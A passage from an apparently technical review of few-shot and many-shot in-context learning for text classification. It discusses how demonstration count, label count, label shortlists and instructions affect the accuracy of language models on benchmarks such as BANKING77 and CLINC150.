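Qwen lost more than 11 points on QNLI between 256 and 1,024 demonstrations, while its CoLA score continued to rise. Without demonstrations, it scored 20.3% on QNLI. Guessing between two equally common labels would score 50%, so many of Qwen's answers probably matched neither label. Much of the early gain may therefore have come from learning the answer format, and the later fall could likewise reflect badly formed answers as well as wrong labels.

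Ou and colleagues use these curves to argue for their system, which chooses the number of demonstrations for each input. It raised Qwen's QNLI score to 82.5%, but it also puts the most relevant demonstrations first, so the improvement can't be attributed to the number of demonstrations alone.

In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) report declines in performance that invalid answers can't explain, because they always chose the valid label with the highest probability under the model. They tested five small models with up to 15 demonstrations on three tasks that involve judging whether one sentence supports or answers another. Llama 3.1 8B did best with a single demonstration on all three tasks, and on QNLI its performance only declined as more were added. Gemma 2 9B did best with 10 or 15. Phi-4-mini gave nearly every text the same label on one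 task when it had five demonstrations or fewer, but with 15 it almost matched Gemma. If the researchers had stopped at five, they would have concluded that demonstrations harm Phi-4-mini.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports a similar U-shaped curve for Llama 3.3 70B, whose performance dropped sharply with the first few examples and then partly recovered. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) describes the opposite pattern, "over-prompting", in which accuracy declines once a prompt contains too many examples. This happened with some of the models tested on classifying software requirements, even though the examples came from the same domain. In *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025), which classified table rows instead of ordinary texts, performance improved up to 16 examples and then gradually declined.

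Whether more demonstrations seem to help can also depend on the measure. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) asked five models to assign texts to reading levels, using up to three demonstrations per level. They measured how well the models ranked texts from easy to hard with a correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking. It rose from 0.603 with no demonstrations to 0.646 with one per level, then fell to 0.640 with two and 0.634 with three. But the share of texts assigned to exactly the right level rose with each added demonstration. The demonstrations after the first apparently helped the models place the boundaries between levels.

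### How does a model use a thousand demonstrations?

A transformer uses the demonstrations through attention, the operation that lets one position in a text draw information from earlier positions. When the model is about to write a label, it computes a query vector $q$ at that position. Every earlier token $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which the model compares with the query, and a value vector $v_i$, which holds the information to pass on. In a single attention step, the weight on each token and the combined result are

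$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each key. The weights add up to 1, and a token whose key closely matches the query gets a large share.

Suppose the prompt contains the shop's six tickets and a new one reads "I paid twice for the same kettle". The most similar example is the ticket from the customer who was charged twice, so the tokens of that ticket and its label get large weights, and the information they pass on favours "refund". This resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier in which more similar texts count for more. The resemblance is only approximate, because a real model repeats the operation many times in parallel and in successive layers.

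Alternatively, the model may gradually work out a boundary between the labels as it reads, with each demonstration refining what it learned from earlier ones. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by restricting which demonstrations could influence one another. They divided the prompt into blocks and let each demonstration attend only to its own block, two neighbouring blocks and the first block. The text to be classified could still attend to everything.

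On BANKING77, blocks of 50 demonstrations were enough to recover 95% of the accuracy obtained with unrestricted attention. Restricting attention to blocks should have reduced accuracy much more if the model needed to combine evidence across the whole set while reading it. Once blocks contained about ten demonstrations, adding more blocks raised accuracy substantially. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that long prompts help mainly because they give the model more examples to retrieve from. The test doesn't rule out a more complicated calculation at the last step, when the model processes the new text and can still combine information from all the demonstrations.

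Nearby demonstrations do need to influence one another. With blocks of fewer than ten demonstrations, accuracy fell almost to zero. Sorting the demonstrations by label also lowered another Llama 2 model's accuracy by 25.7 points on CLINC150 with 1,169 demonstrations. That prompt had just under eight demonstrations per label, so after sorting, most of a demonstration's closest neighbours shared its label. Bertsch and colleagues infer that the model represents a demonstration more usefully when examples with other labels are close by. For example, placing a message about a found card near one about a lost card may help the model distinguish them.

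*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared the answers of three language models with those of a nearest-neighbour classifier and a logistic regression. Each received the same demonstrations, up to 30 texts similar to the one being classified. The paper measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical answers. On AG News, GPT-4o-mini and the nearest-neighbour classifier had a kappa of 0.86 with 20 demonstrations. Both were right on nearly 90% of texts, so kappa would have been about 0.72 if they had made their mistakes independently. Some of the mistakes they shared may come from texts that are hard for any classifier.

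On film-review phrases from SST-2, the resemblance was much weaker. GPT-4o-mini scored 92% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 73%, so the model can't have been just copying the labels of similar texts. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that agreement was higher on datasets where the retrieved demonstrations were more relevant to the test text. They suggest that the model relies on its earlier training when they are less relevant. This correlation comes from six datasets, and the researchers did not vary relevance on its own. The language models agreed slightly more with the nearest-neighbour classifier than with logistic regression, which is at best weak evidence that they work more like the nearest-neighbour classifier.

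Retrieval would explain why accuracy keeps improving for so long and why the gains eventually shrink. Each randomly chosen example makes the prompt more likely to contain a close match for the next text, but a prompt with many examples already has one for most texts. Bertsch and colleagues' results fit this account. On BANKING77, choosing examples by word overlap with the text instead of at random improved accuracy by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example and by 4.9 points when it held 1,500. A model that works this way can become very accurate without ever applying the rule the shop intended.

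### Why does accuracy sometimes fall?

Ordinary reshuffling of demonstrations has too little effect to explain the largest drops in performance. In Bertsch and colleagues' tests, reshuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many predictions as reshuffling ten. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) cites a second study that also found order mattered less with many demonstrations on standard classification tasks. However, grouping demonstrations by label may have caused one of the steepest drops in the recent work.

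When Upasani and colleagues chose the most similar demonstrations from every label, accuracy on BANKING77 fell from 83.4% with one demonstration per label to 67.4% with 70. They attribute the fall to redundancy. However, a prompt of the same length with randomly chosen demonstrations scored 82.3%. The two prompts must have shared many texts, because 70 demonstrations per label is 5,390 in total, more than half of the dataset's 10,003 training texts. A difference in content therefore seems unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. If they assembled the similarity-based prompt label by label, grouping the demonstrations by label could have caused much of the gap.

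Another explanation is that each new demonstration reduces the attention given to the others, because the weights in the formula above add up to 1. Suppose one close match gets 100 times the weight of any other demonstration. It receives 91% of the attention when there are ten others, but only 9% when there are 1,000. The answer may not change, though. If the 1,000 others are spread evenly over 77 labels, each label receives about 13 units of weight from them, compared with 100 from the close match. Random additions will also include new close matches. Adding demonstrations from most to least similar should do more harm, because each one is a worse match than the last.

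Upasani and colleagues suggest competition for attention as a reason performance falls with very long prompts, but they didn't test it. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) offers a related explanation for its translation results, where gains levelled off after roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations, far below the models' limit of a million. Bertsch and colleagues' results count against competition as a general rule. Even when they selected demonstrations by word overlap, accuracy on BANKING77 with the longest prompts was at most 1.2 points below the best, although they added random texts once they ran out of overlapping ones.

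A third idea is that demonstrations distort the model's internal representation of the text. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested this with 12 open models on Ukrainian news topics and court-case outcomes. He took the vector $h$ at the position where the model gives its answer and measured how far a few-shot prompt moved it from its zero-shot position:

$$\text{shift}_{\text{FS}} = 1 - \cos(h_{\text{ZS}}, h_{\text{FS}})$$

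If distortion were the problem, models with a larger shift should have benefited less from demonstrations. But a few-shot prompt is also five to eight times as long as a zero-shot one, and the added length might move the vector whatever the demonstrations contain. Ovcharov therefore replaced the demonstrations with random text of the same length, measured the shift again, and subtracted it:

$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = \text{shift}_{\text{FS}} - \text{shift}_{\text{random}}$$

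The total shift had almost no relationship with the change in news accuracy (a correlation of 0.20 across the ten models that gave usable answers). For the part of the shift due to the demonstrations' content, the correlation was 0.65, so models whose representations changed more in response to that content tended to gain more accuracy. That correlation drops to 0.50 when one model is excluded, and the corresponding result for court cases was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that content-driven shifts help, but it undermines the assumption that a large shift is a sign of harm.

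Prompt length matters less here than Ovcharov suggests. He attributes between 11 and 79% of the shift to length in individual models, and less than a third in nine of the 12, but his summary gives the range as 40 to 79%. The 79% figure is for Llama 3.3 70B, his main example of a model harmed by demonstrations. It classified 119 of the 204 news texts correctly without demonstrations and 114 with them. When Ovcharov blocked its attention to the demonstrations, it classified 121 correctly. The initial drop of five texts was not statistically significant, though he takes the later improvement as proof that the demonstrations were doing harm. He also used a compressed version of the model, which may behave differently from the original.

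Ovcharov's measurements also test one version of the attention explanation, that demonstrations do harm by drawing attention away from the text to be classified. If they did, the models that attended most to the demonstrations should have gained least, but he found no such relationship. Mistral Nemo 12B, for example, gave the demonstrations 72% of the attention he measured and gained 26 points on news topics. All his prompts were short, so his results don't show what happens with thousands of demonstrations.

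Adding examples sometimes hurts because the prompt becomes too long and the software cuts off part of the text to be classified. In Thieffry and Martinc's experiments, this happened in at least one prompt for a quarter of the documents in Newsela, the readability dataset with the longest documents. The ranking score on Newsela fell with every added demonstration, from 0.797 to 0.751. On WeeBit, which has the shortest documents, no text was cut off, and the ranking score rose from 0.553 to 0.642.

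### When are more demonstrations worth adding?

Examples can help most when the label names and instruction leave much of the intended rule unstated. In Narnoli and Surdeanu's tests, GPT-4o-mini scored 92% on SST-2 with both one example and 30, since it could already recognise a positive review. On a dataset of offensive posts, its score rose from 58% to 74% over the same range. People disagree about what counts as offensive, so the model may have needed examples to infer which posts these annotators would label offensive.

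The demonstrations must also contain the information that decides the label. Ovcharov's two tasks both had seven labels, but demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 24 points on news topics and only 3.4 on court cases. Court cases typically ran from 5,000 to 30,000 characters, so he cut each one to its first 300 to fit them into the prompt. These openings left out the facts a model would need to learn why a case succeeded.

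Tasks with many labels need more examples to cover them all. A thousand demonstrations from CLINC150 give fewer than seven per label, compared with 500 per label in a two-label task. This may be why Bertsch and colleagues kept seeing gains on intent datasets as they added many more examples, while performance on two-label tasks often levelled off or declined much sooner. In a prompt of that size, mixing examples with different labels avoids the performance lost by sorting them by label.

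Even under good conditions, whether more examples help depends on the model. *QCalEval* (2026) tested models on classifying plots from quantum-computing experiments, a task that uses images instead of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 44.4% without examples to 84.7% with a five-shot prompt. All five Qwen3.5 models, including the largest, did best with a one-shot prompt and got worse with more examples, so a bigger model is not necessarily better at using them.

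Models trained to reason before they answer may need fewer examples. In Thieffry and Martinc's study, the first example per level improved the ranking score by 0.080 when a model answered directly, but by only 0.016 when it used its built-in reasoning. The benefit for assigning the exact level was much closer between the two modes. Reasoning seems to have helped the models judge which of two texts was harder, but they still needed examples to learn where one school grade ended and the next began.

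## Why does accuracy fall as the number of labels grows?

A task with more labels usually has fewer examples of each label, finer distinctions between labels, and a longer list for the model to read. Any of these can lower accuracy, and most comparisons change several at once. In the tests that come closest to separating these effects, recent models lost little accuracy from the length of the list, at least up to about 200 labels. Most of their remaining errors came from confusing a few similar labels. A longer list may lower accuracy more when the model also has to reject texts that fit none of the labels.

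### The 174-label test

*LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 language models on six datasets with 28 to 174 labels, using one to five demonstrations of every label. The hardest dataset, Discovery, asks which of 174 linking words or phrases, such as "however", connects two sentences. With one demonstration per label, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 14% and no other model reached 3%. A fine-tuned BERT model scored 87%.

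Eleven of the models scored zero. Random guessing would get about three of the 500 test texts right, so many of their answers were probably not valid labels. BERT also had more training data. Discovery contains at least 10,000 examples of each linking word, while the longest prompts held five of each.

Li and colleagues designed the benchmark to test how well models use long prompts, but the Discovery results are of little use for this because nearly every model failed even with the shortest prompt. Bertsch and colleagues left out such tasks for that reason. Gemini is a partial exception, as its accuracy fell from 14% with a 10,000-token prompt to 2.8% with a 50,000-token prompt.

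The number of labels doesn't explain the results on the other datasets either. GPT-4 Turbo reached 84.4% accuracy on BANKING77, which has 77 labels, but an F1 score of only 57.7 on DialogRE, which has 36. In DialogRE, the model has to identify how people or things mentioned in dialogue from the sitcom *Friends* are related, so it has to follow a conversation as well as choose a label.

### Do newer models do worse with more labels?

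Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (July 2026) also found no simple relationship between the number of labels and accuracy in a larger comparison, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. They tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion weights. The table shows the models' average zero-shot accuracy.

| Dataset | Source of the queries | Labels | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
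| SNIPS | smart-home assistant | 7 | 80.7 |
| Curekart | health-supplement shop | 20 | 36.4 |
| Sofmattress | mattress shop | 20 | 37.8 |
| Powerplay11 | fantasy cricket | 53 | 29.9 |
| MASSIVE | voice assistant | 60 | 43.2 |
| BANKING77 | bank customers | 77 | 38.8 |
| MTOP | Facebook's assistant | 117 | 34.8 |
| CLINC150 | general assistant | 150 | 46.8 |

Across all eight datasets, the rank correlation between the number of labels and accuracy is close to zero. SNIPS, with only seven labels, is by far the easiest, but CLINC150 has the most labels and the second-highest accuracy. Curekart, Sofmattress and Powerplay11 contain real messages from deployed systems, and these may be harder to classify than the queries crowd workers wrote for CLINC150.

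The averages are only a rough guide to difficulty. For the other five datasets, Ganesh and colleagues used the first 500 test texts in file order and didn't check whether these were representative. They also counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a label exactly after minor clean-up, so some of the errors may be cases where the model chose the right label but wrote its name inexactly.

Larger models score much higher. In El Assadi and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 85% on BANKING77 with no demonstrations, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo had reached two years earlier with five demonstrations per label.

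### How many examples can each label have?

When the total number of examples is fixed, each added label leaves fewer for the others. This may be why the models in Wu and colleagues' tests needed more demonstrations for 13 categories than for two. Texts in BANKING77 average 28 tokens, so five demonstrations for each of its 77 labels take up about 10,800 tokens. Texts in Discovery average 61 tokens, so five for each of its 174 labels take up about 53,000. A 10,800-token prompt has room for only one demonstration per label on Discovery, but 192 per label on a two-label task with texts as short as BANKING77's. Current models can read far more than 53,000 tokens, but a longer prompt requires more computation for every text they classify.

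Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive a formula for how quickly errors should increase. Suppose each text is a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, and $m$ labels share $D$ training texts equally. Each label then has $D/m$ texts. As that number falls, the typical distance from a new text to the nearest training text with the same label grows in proportion to $(D/m)^{-1/d}$. Adding labels also packs their regions closer together, so the classifier's output has to change more sharply between neighbouring points. That steepness grows at least as fast as $m^{1/d}$. If it grows no faster than this, multiplying the two effects gives an upper bound on the error $E$ that scales as

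$$E \sim m^{2/d} D^{-1/d}$$

Half of the exponent on $m$ therefore comes from having fewer examples per label and half from crowding.

Nadgir and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of 100 kinds of object. When they grouped the objects into classes by meaning, the error of a trained image classifier followed the curve $0.036\,m^{0.31} + 0.02$, so ten times as many classes roughly doubled the part of the error that depends on $m$. When they grouped the objects at random, the error hardly changed with the number of classes. Even with only a few random groups, a classifier still has to tell most of the 100 objects apart, so the task isn't much easier. This suggests that how fine the distinctions are matters more than the number of labels. However, the experiment used images and a trained classifier, and a zero-shot language model has no training set $D$ to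 which the formula could apply.

### Which labels do models confuse?

Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 models from 15 families on MASSIVE, which has 60 labels. Although hundreds of confusions between labels were possible, the most common error for 21 of the models was labeling a request to play music as "music query". This is probably because the two label names overlap in meaning and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. If so, adding an unrelated label such as "set alarm" should lower accuracy only slightly, while adding another label about music could lower it a lot.

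People find some label sets hard too. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) used MIntRec2.0, a set of dialogues from television shows with 30 intent classes. They cite an earlier finding that people labeled only 64% of the in-scope lines correctly, and they note that many lines fit more than one label. Their best system scored 42%.

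Clearer label names can help a little. Ganesh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a language model rewrote the label names to make them more distinct, and accuracy on Powerplay11 improved by up to 5.2 points. But whoever writes the names can't convey a boundary they don't know about, such as which label BANKING77's designers chose for messages about a lost card that has been found.

### Does a shorter list of labels help?

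If the length of the label list were the main problem, showing a model only the most plausible labels should fix most of its errors. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AdaMenu* with decision models, which read a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer.

Their method searches a bank of labelled texts for up to 50 that share words with the new one. It then adds up the similarity scores $s$ of the retrieved texts for each label:

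$$r_x(y) = \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} s(x, x_i)$$

The shortlist contains the highest-scoring labels that together make up 95% of the total score, with at least two labels and at most 26. The model receives these labels but none of the retrieved texts. The table shows the accuracy of Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe. In the "label tree" column, Jev chose a broad category first and then narrowed it down.

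| Label set | Labels | Full list | Shortlist | Correct label on shortlist | Label tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 77 | 79.3 | 80.1 | 99.0 | no tree |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 92.3 | 93.0 | 98.2 | 69.9 |
| DBpedia (detailed version) | 219 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 75.1 |
| O*NET (occupations) | 1,016 | too long | 70.1 | 86.2 | 44.4 |

Cutting BANKING77's 77 labels to an average of 12 raised Jev's accuracy by less than a point. Jev still mislabeled 19.9% of queries, although the shortlist omitted the correct label for only 1.0%. For at least 18.9% of queries, then, it chose the wrong label from a short list of similar ones that included the right answer. Among the other models, the open model Eikos-4B gained the most, improving by 5.6 to 7.2 points on the three smaller label sets. Long lists therefore hurt some models, but they don't account for most of the errors on BANKING77. Yan and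 colleagues didn't test ordinary chat models, which might be more sensitive to long lists.

A shortlist is more useful when the full list doesn't fit. Jev accepts at most 255 options, so it can't choose directly from all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, a United States government database. The search put the correct occupation on the shortlist for 86.2% of job titles, so no model choosing from the shortlist could score higher than that.

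Milios and colleagues also retrieved labelled texts, but put the texts themselves in the prompt. With 20 demonstrations, a model sees at most 20 of BANKING77's 77 labels, along with examples of how the annotators used them. Llama 2 70B reached 92.1% on BANKING77 when given as many retrieved demonstrations as its prompt could hold. A fine-tuned DeBERTa that had the same ten examples per label reached 88.4%. Llama 2's score is 12 points higher than Jev's with its shortlist, even though Llama 2 is three years older. The two studies used different test texts, but a gap this large suggests that the examples provide information about the labels that a list of names doesn't.

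Milios and colleagues found further support for this when they replaced the retrieved texts with others that had the same labels but were less similar to the input. Accuracy on HWU64 fell. Changing the label names to "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on also lowered accuracy, but the models still improved as demonstrations were added. The models were evidently using both the label names and the examples.

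Retrieval works poorly when texts with the same label have little in common. GoEmotions is a set of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". "Neutral" was among the three most frequently retrieved labels for only 9% of neutral comments, presumably because a neutral comment can be about anything. With ten examples per label, Llama 2 70B had a macro F1 of 29.1% on this dataset, compared with 27.8% for the best of the trained classifiers.

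### Late labels and invalid names

Some models do better on labels whose demonstrations come near the end of the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this on TacRED, which has 41 labels, with three demonstrations per label. When they grouped the demonstrations by label instead of scattering them, models such as Mistral 7B correctly classified almost no texts except those whose labels came last. As the number of labels grows, more of them are far from the end of the prompt, so this bias could get worse.

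Grouping examples by label also lowered accuracy by 20.3% for GPT-4 Turbo and 22.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Position bias can't explain these drops, because they didn't depend on where a label appeared. Bertsch and colleagues' explanation for a similar drop fits better. They suggest that examples are more useful next to examples with other labels.

A language model that writes its answer freely can also invent a label. In *TRACER* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the full list of CLINC150's 150 in-scope labels and had to reply in a fixed data format, yet it occasionally produced labels that weren't on the list, seven in all, such as "pause_music". The format apparently required a label but didn't restrict it to the permitted names.

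Constrained decoding prevents this by allowing only valid labels as output. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *REIC*, describe a version that Amazon researchers built for customer-service requests. It adds each candidate label to the prompt in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it. For a label $t$ made up of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_s$, the score is

$$\text{score}(t) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \log P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

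Dividing by the length $s$ keeps long label names from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. The system then chooses the highest-scoring candidate.

Constrained decoding removes invalid answers but doesn't help a model choose between valid ones, so it can raise accuracy by at most the share of answers that were invalid. Milios and colleagues found few invalid answers, and even fewer as they added demonstrations. They replaced each one with the valid label closest in meaning, which takes less computation than constrained decoding when a label name contains several tokens.

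### Does it help to choose a broad category first?

A classifier can also avoid a long list of labels by choosing a broad category and then a label within it. Yan and colleagues report that TypeSafe recommends this approach for Jev, with a search that keeps several promising paths open in case the first choice was wrong. In all 13 of their comparisons, accuracy was 17 to 31 points lower with this approach than when the model saw every label at once, even with three paths open.

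On CLINC150, when the models chose a domain first and followed only the most probable path, most errors came from the choice of domain. The six models chose the correct domain out of ten for only 59 to 76% of queries. When they were given all 150 labels together, the label they chose was in the correct domain at least 92% of the time. For example, the correct label for "the amount i owe to clay electric" is "bill balance", which the dataset places under banking. Five of the six models chose the "utility" domain, which contains things like timers and calculators, so the correct label was not among their options in the next step.

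The domain names seem to be the problem, because it is harder to tell what belongs under "utility" than under "bill balance". Yan and colleagues gave the models only these names, so fuller descriptions of each domain might have prevented many of the errors.

Nadgir and colleagues' theory shows why splitting a decision could help in principle. If a task with $N$ labels becomes a series of choices among $m_1, m_2, \dots$ options, the bound on the total error is proportional to a sum instead of a single term:

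$$N^{2/d} \quad \text{becomes} \quad m_1^{2/d} + m_2^{2/d} + \dots$$

For CLINC150, that means comparing one choice among 150 labels with a choice among ten domains followed by one among 15 labels. Splitting the choice this way lowers the bound by 8% if $d = 6.45$, the value from the photograph experiment, but raises it by 43% if $d = 15$, an earlier estimate for the same photographs. The calculation also assumes that each step's error depends only on its number of options. Yan and colleagues' results contradict this, since choosing among the ten domains was harder than choosing among the 15 labels within a domain.

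REIC doesn't show whether arranging labels in a hierarchy improves accuracy, because all the methods it compares used one. Zhang and colleagues arranged about 1,000 intent classes from two Amazon lines of business in levels, so that each decision involved fewer than 50 options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.227 with no examples and 0.419 with retrieved ones. Fine-tuning on 52,499 labelled requests gave better results. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.516, and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that received the same retrieved examples as Claude scored 0.572.

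That advantage disappeared on unfamiliar labels. When Zhang and colleagues trained their model on one line of business, with about 70 intent classes, and tested it on the other, with more than 800, it scored 28.3%, while Claude with retrieved examples scored 38.9%.

### Why is it harder to reject texts that fit no label?

Many classifiers must also recognise out-of-scope inputs, and each additional label gives such an input another chance to look like a match. Suppose an out-of-scope query has a 1% chance of seeming to fit any given label, independently of the others. The chance that it seems to fit at least one of $L$ labels is

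$$1 - 0.99^L$$

If each wrong label independently had a 1% chance of scoring higher than the correct one, the chance that at least one would do so is 5% with five wrong labels, 54% with 77 and 78% with 150. Real labels aren't independent, so errors should increase more slowly in practice, but they should still increase.

In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) tested this in a controlled experiment. They wrote example queries for 20 narrow shopping intents, such as asking for laptops within a budget or asking whether a particular laptop has enough memory. They made broader labels by merging up to five related intents, and varied the number of labels from one to five. For each combination of label breadth and number of labels, they averaged results over ten randomly assembled datasets.

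The language models' accuracy on in-scope queries fell as the number of labels grew, but changed little when the labels became broader. Both changes made the models worse at detecting out-of-scope queries, and adding labels reduced this ability faster than it reduced in-scope accuracy. A small trained classifier lost less of its ability to detect out-of-scope queries. The experiment isolates the effect of the number of labels better than a comparison between datasets can, but it used at most five labels, so it provides little evidence about what happens with 77 or 150.

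The way Arora and colleagues measured detection may also put language models at a disadvantage. They used the probability that a random in-scope query gets a higher score than a random out-of-scope one, with ties counting as half. The trained classifier gave graded scores, while a language model's score was 1 if it chose any in-scope label and 0 if it didn't. If the model accepts a share $a$ of in-scope queries and rejects a share $r$ of out-of-scope ones, the measure reduces to

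$$ar + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a(1-r) + (1-a)r\right] = \frac{a+r}{2}$$

The language model is scored at a single cut-off, whereas the trained classifier is scored on how well it ranks queries across all cut-offs.

On six datasets of real customer queries, the better language models detected more out-of-scope queries than the trained classifier. Mistral Large detected 64% on average, compared with 49% for the best version of the classifier. On one dataset, Mistral Large detected only 27% and the classifier detected none.

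Shortening the list of labels can improve detection of out-of-scope texts even when it barely changes in-scope accuracy. Castillo-López and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on ten examples per label and passed the texts it was unsure about to a language model, along with a shortlist of BERT's most probable labels. On a small set of hospital conversations with eight intents, the shortlist changed in-scope accuracy by less than a point for all three language models. Judging from their scores, the test set had only 27 out-of-scope lines. With Mixtral, the shortlist raised the number of these the system caught from 2 to 15, but it also raised the number of in-scope lines wrongly rejected from 1 to 32. With DeepSeek-R1, the number caught rose from 6 to 9. On MIntRec2.0, the shortlist made little difference to detection with DeepSeek-R1 or Llama 3.

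Arora and colleagues had more success with a separate check. Their system has Mistral 7B choose the best in-scope label, then compares the model's internal vector for the query with its vectors for known examples of that label, and rejects the query if the vectors differ too much. On Powerplay11, the share of out-of-scope queries it caught rose from 20.5% to 95.0%, but in-scope accuracy fell from 68.9% to 41.1%. The method therefore suits cases where a wrong answer is worse than passing the customer to a person.

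The wording of the prompt also affects how many out-of-scope queries a model catches and how many false alarms it raises. In *Prompting for the Unknown*, Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026) removed some of the classes from BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64 and treated their queries as out-of-scope. Asking a model directly whether a query was an outlier caught more of these queries than asking it to choose a label or answer "unknown" if unsure, but it also produced more false alarms.

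Grote and colleagues also compared the errors of four language models with those of three trained classifiers, taking a majority vote within each group. The two groups tended to make the same mistakes on in-scope queries (a correlation of 0.50), but the correlation was only 0.14 on out-of-scope queries, so when one group wrongly accepts an out-of-scope query, the other often rejects it. A system that accepts a label only when both groups agree should therefore accept fewer out-of-scope queries than either group would alone, though it would also reject more in-scope queries.

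## Do models follow the instructions or the examples?

Language models use both instructions and examples, and which has more influence varies widely between models. When the two agree on the rule, a correct answer doesn't show which one the model followed, so researchers corrupt one or make them conflict. Their tests suggest that examples sometimes do little more than indicate which familiar task to perform, although larger models can also learn an unfamiliar rule from them. Written definitions also improve accuracy, but label names still strongly affect the answers of the small models that researchers have tested.

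### Recognising a familiar task or learning a new one

Pan and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways in which examples can help, task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the examples help the model identify a task it already learned in pre-training. In task learning, the model learns a new connection between texts and labels. Even with shuffled labels, the shop's six tickets would show that the texts are customer messages and that the possible answers are "refund" and "not refund", which may be enough for a capable model to guess the task. But if the shop also counted requests for store credit as refunds, the tickets would need correct labels to show that.

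An early experiment seemed to show that examples help models almost entirely by letting them recognize the task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, prompts that usually contained 16 examples, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, this lowered performance by at most about five points in nearly all cases, and by 2.6 points on average for classification.

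In a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried examples with only wrong labels. One model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples. Other changes often hurt more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences cost 3 to 16 points in most of the setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Much of the examples' benefit apparently came from showing the model what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

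These results show that a model can benefit from examples even when texts and labels aren't correctly paired, but they don't show that models can't learn from the pairing. The tasks included sentiment and hate speech classification, which a model could already know from pre-training. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, suggest that in such cases a model may often be recovering a task from its training rather than learning anything new. Some set-ups also did no better than chance on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their performance much on those datasets.

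In a harder test, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, so that the examples called happy texts negative and sad texts positive. Unlike random labels, reversed labels follow a consistent rule that a model can learn. A model that only recognizes the task would still call a happy text positive, while one that learns the task from the examples would call it negative. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meanings, while larger ones could follow the reversed labels. Larger models could also learn labels that were arbitrary words, such as "foo" and "bar". These results rule out the stronger reading of the random-label result, that models never use the pairing of texts with labels.

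Kossen and colleagues (2023) found that labels usually affect a model's predictions, but that it is hard to fully overcome the model's preferences from pre-training with examples. This is evidence against treating in-context learning as ordinary supervised learning, in which enough consistent labels should eventually override such preferences.

The distinction may also explain why studies disagree about how many examples are useful. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples, while Bertsch and colleagues saw accuracy on intent datasets rise with hundreds or thousands. A few examples are enough to identify a familiar task, but learning the boundaries between 77 or 150 labels takes many more, and those examples must be labelled correctly. Milios and colleagues saw improvement even with labels renamed "Class 1" and "Class 2", which supports this explanation because such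 names don't indicate what the labels mean.

### Do instructions matter once there are many examples?

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tried to avoid familiar tasks by testing GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 on nine formal tasks with artificial data, using up to 100 examples. One task was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of zeros, and another was to decide whether "abcabb" occurred in a longer string. The remaining tasks involved reversed strings, stacks of symbols, mazes, paths through graphs and the balance in a vending machine. Eight of the nine required a yes-or-no answer. Each model made 1.89 million predictions in the main tests.

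De Wynter varied the instructions as well as the number of examples. Some prompts described the task, some had no description, and some had a description made of random words. The random-word prompts started with low accuracy, sometimes zero, but on average they improved about two and a half times as fast as the meaningful ones as he added examples. They ended close to or level with the meaningful prompts. Average accuracy across the models peaked at 50 to 100 examples on most tasks.

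Part of this improvement was unrelated to learning the rule. With two examples and no description, average accuracy on five of the yes/no tasks was between 9% and 22%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. De Wynter counted badly formatted answers as wrong, so the first examples must have helped largely by showing the models how to answer. In another test, he gave GPT-4o only examples with the negative label. Average accuracy was at least as high as with the usual mix, although examples of only one label can't show where the boundary between two labels lies.

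De Wynter also tested the models on inputs that differed increasingly from the examples. In a string task, he changed the probabilities with which a program generated the strings but kept the labelling rule the same. Accuracy declined as the inputs became less like the examples, and he takes this as a sign that the models had picked up statistical regularities in the prompt instead of the rule. The decline was slight for most prompt styles. It was steepest for chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for intermediate steps before the answer, but for those prompts the variation around the average decline was larger than the decline itself.

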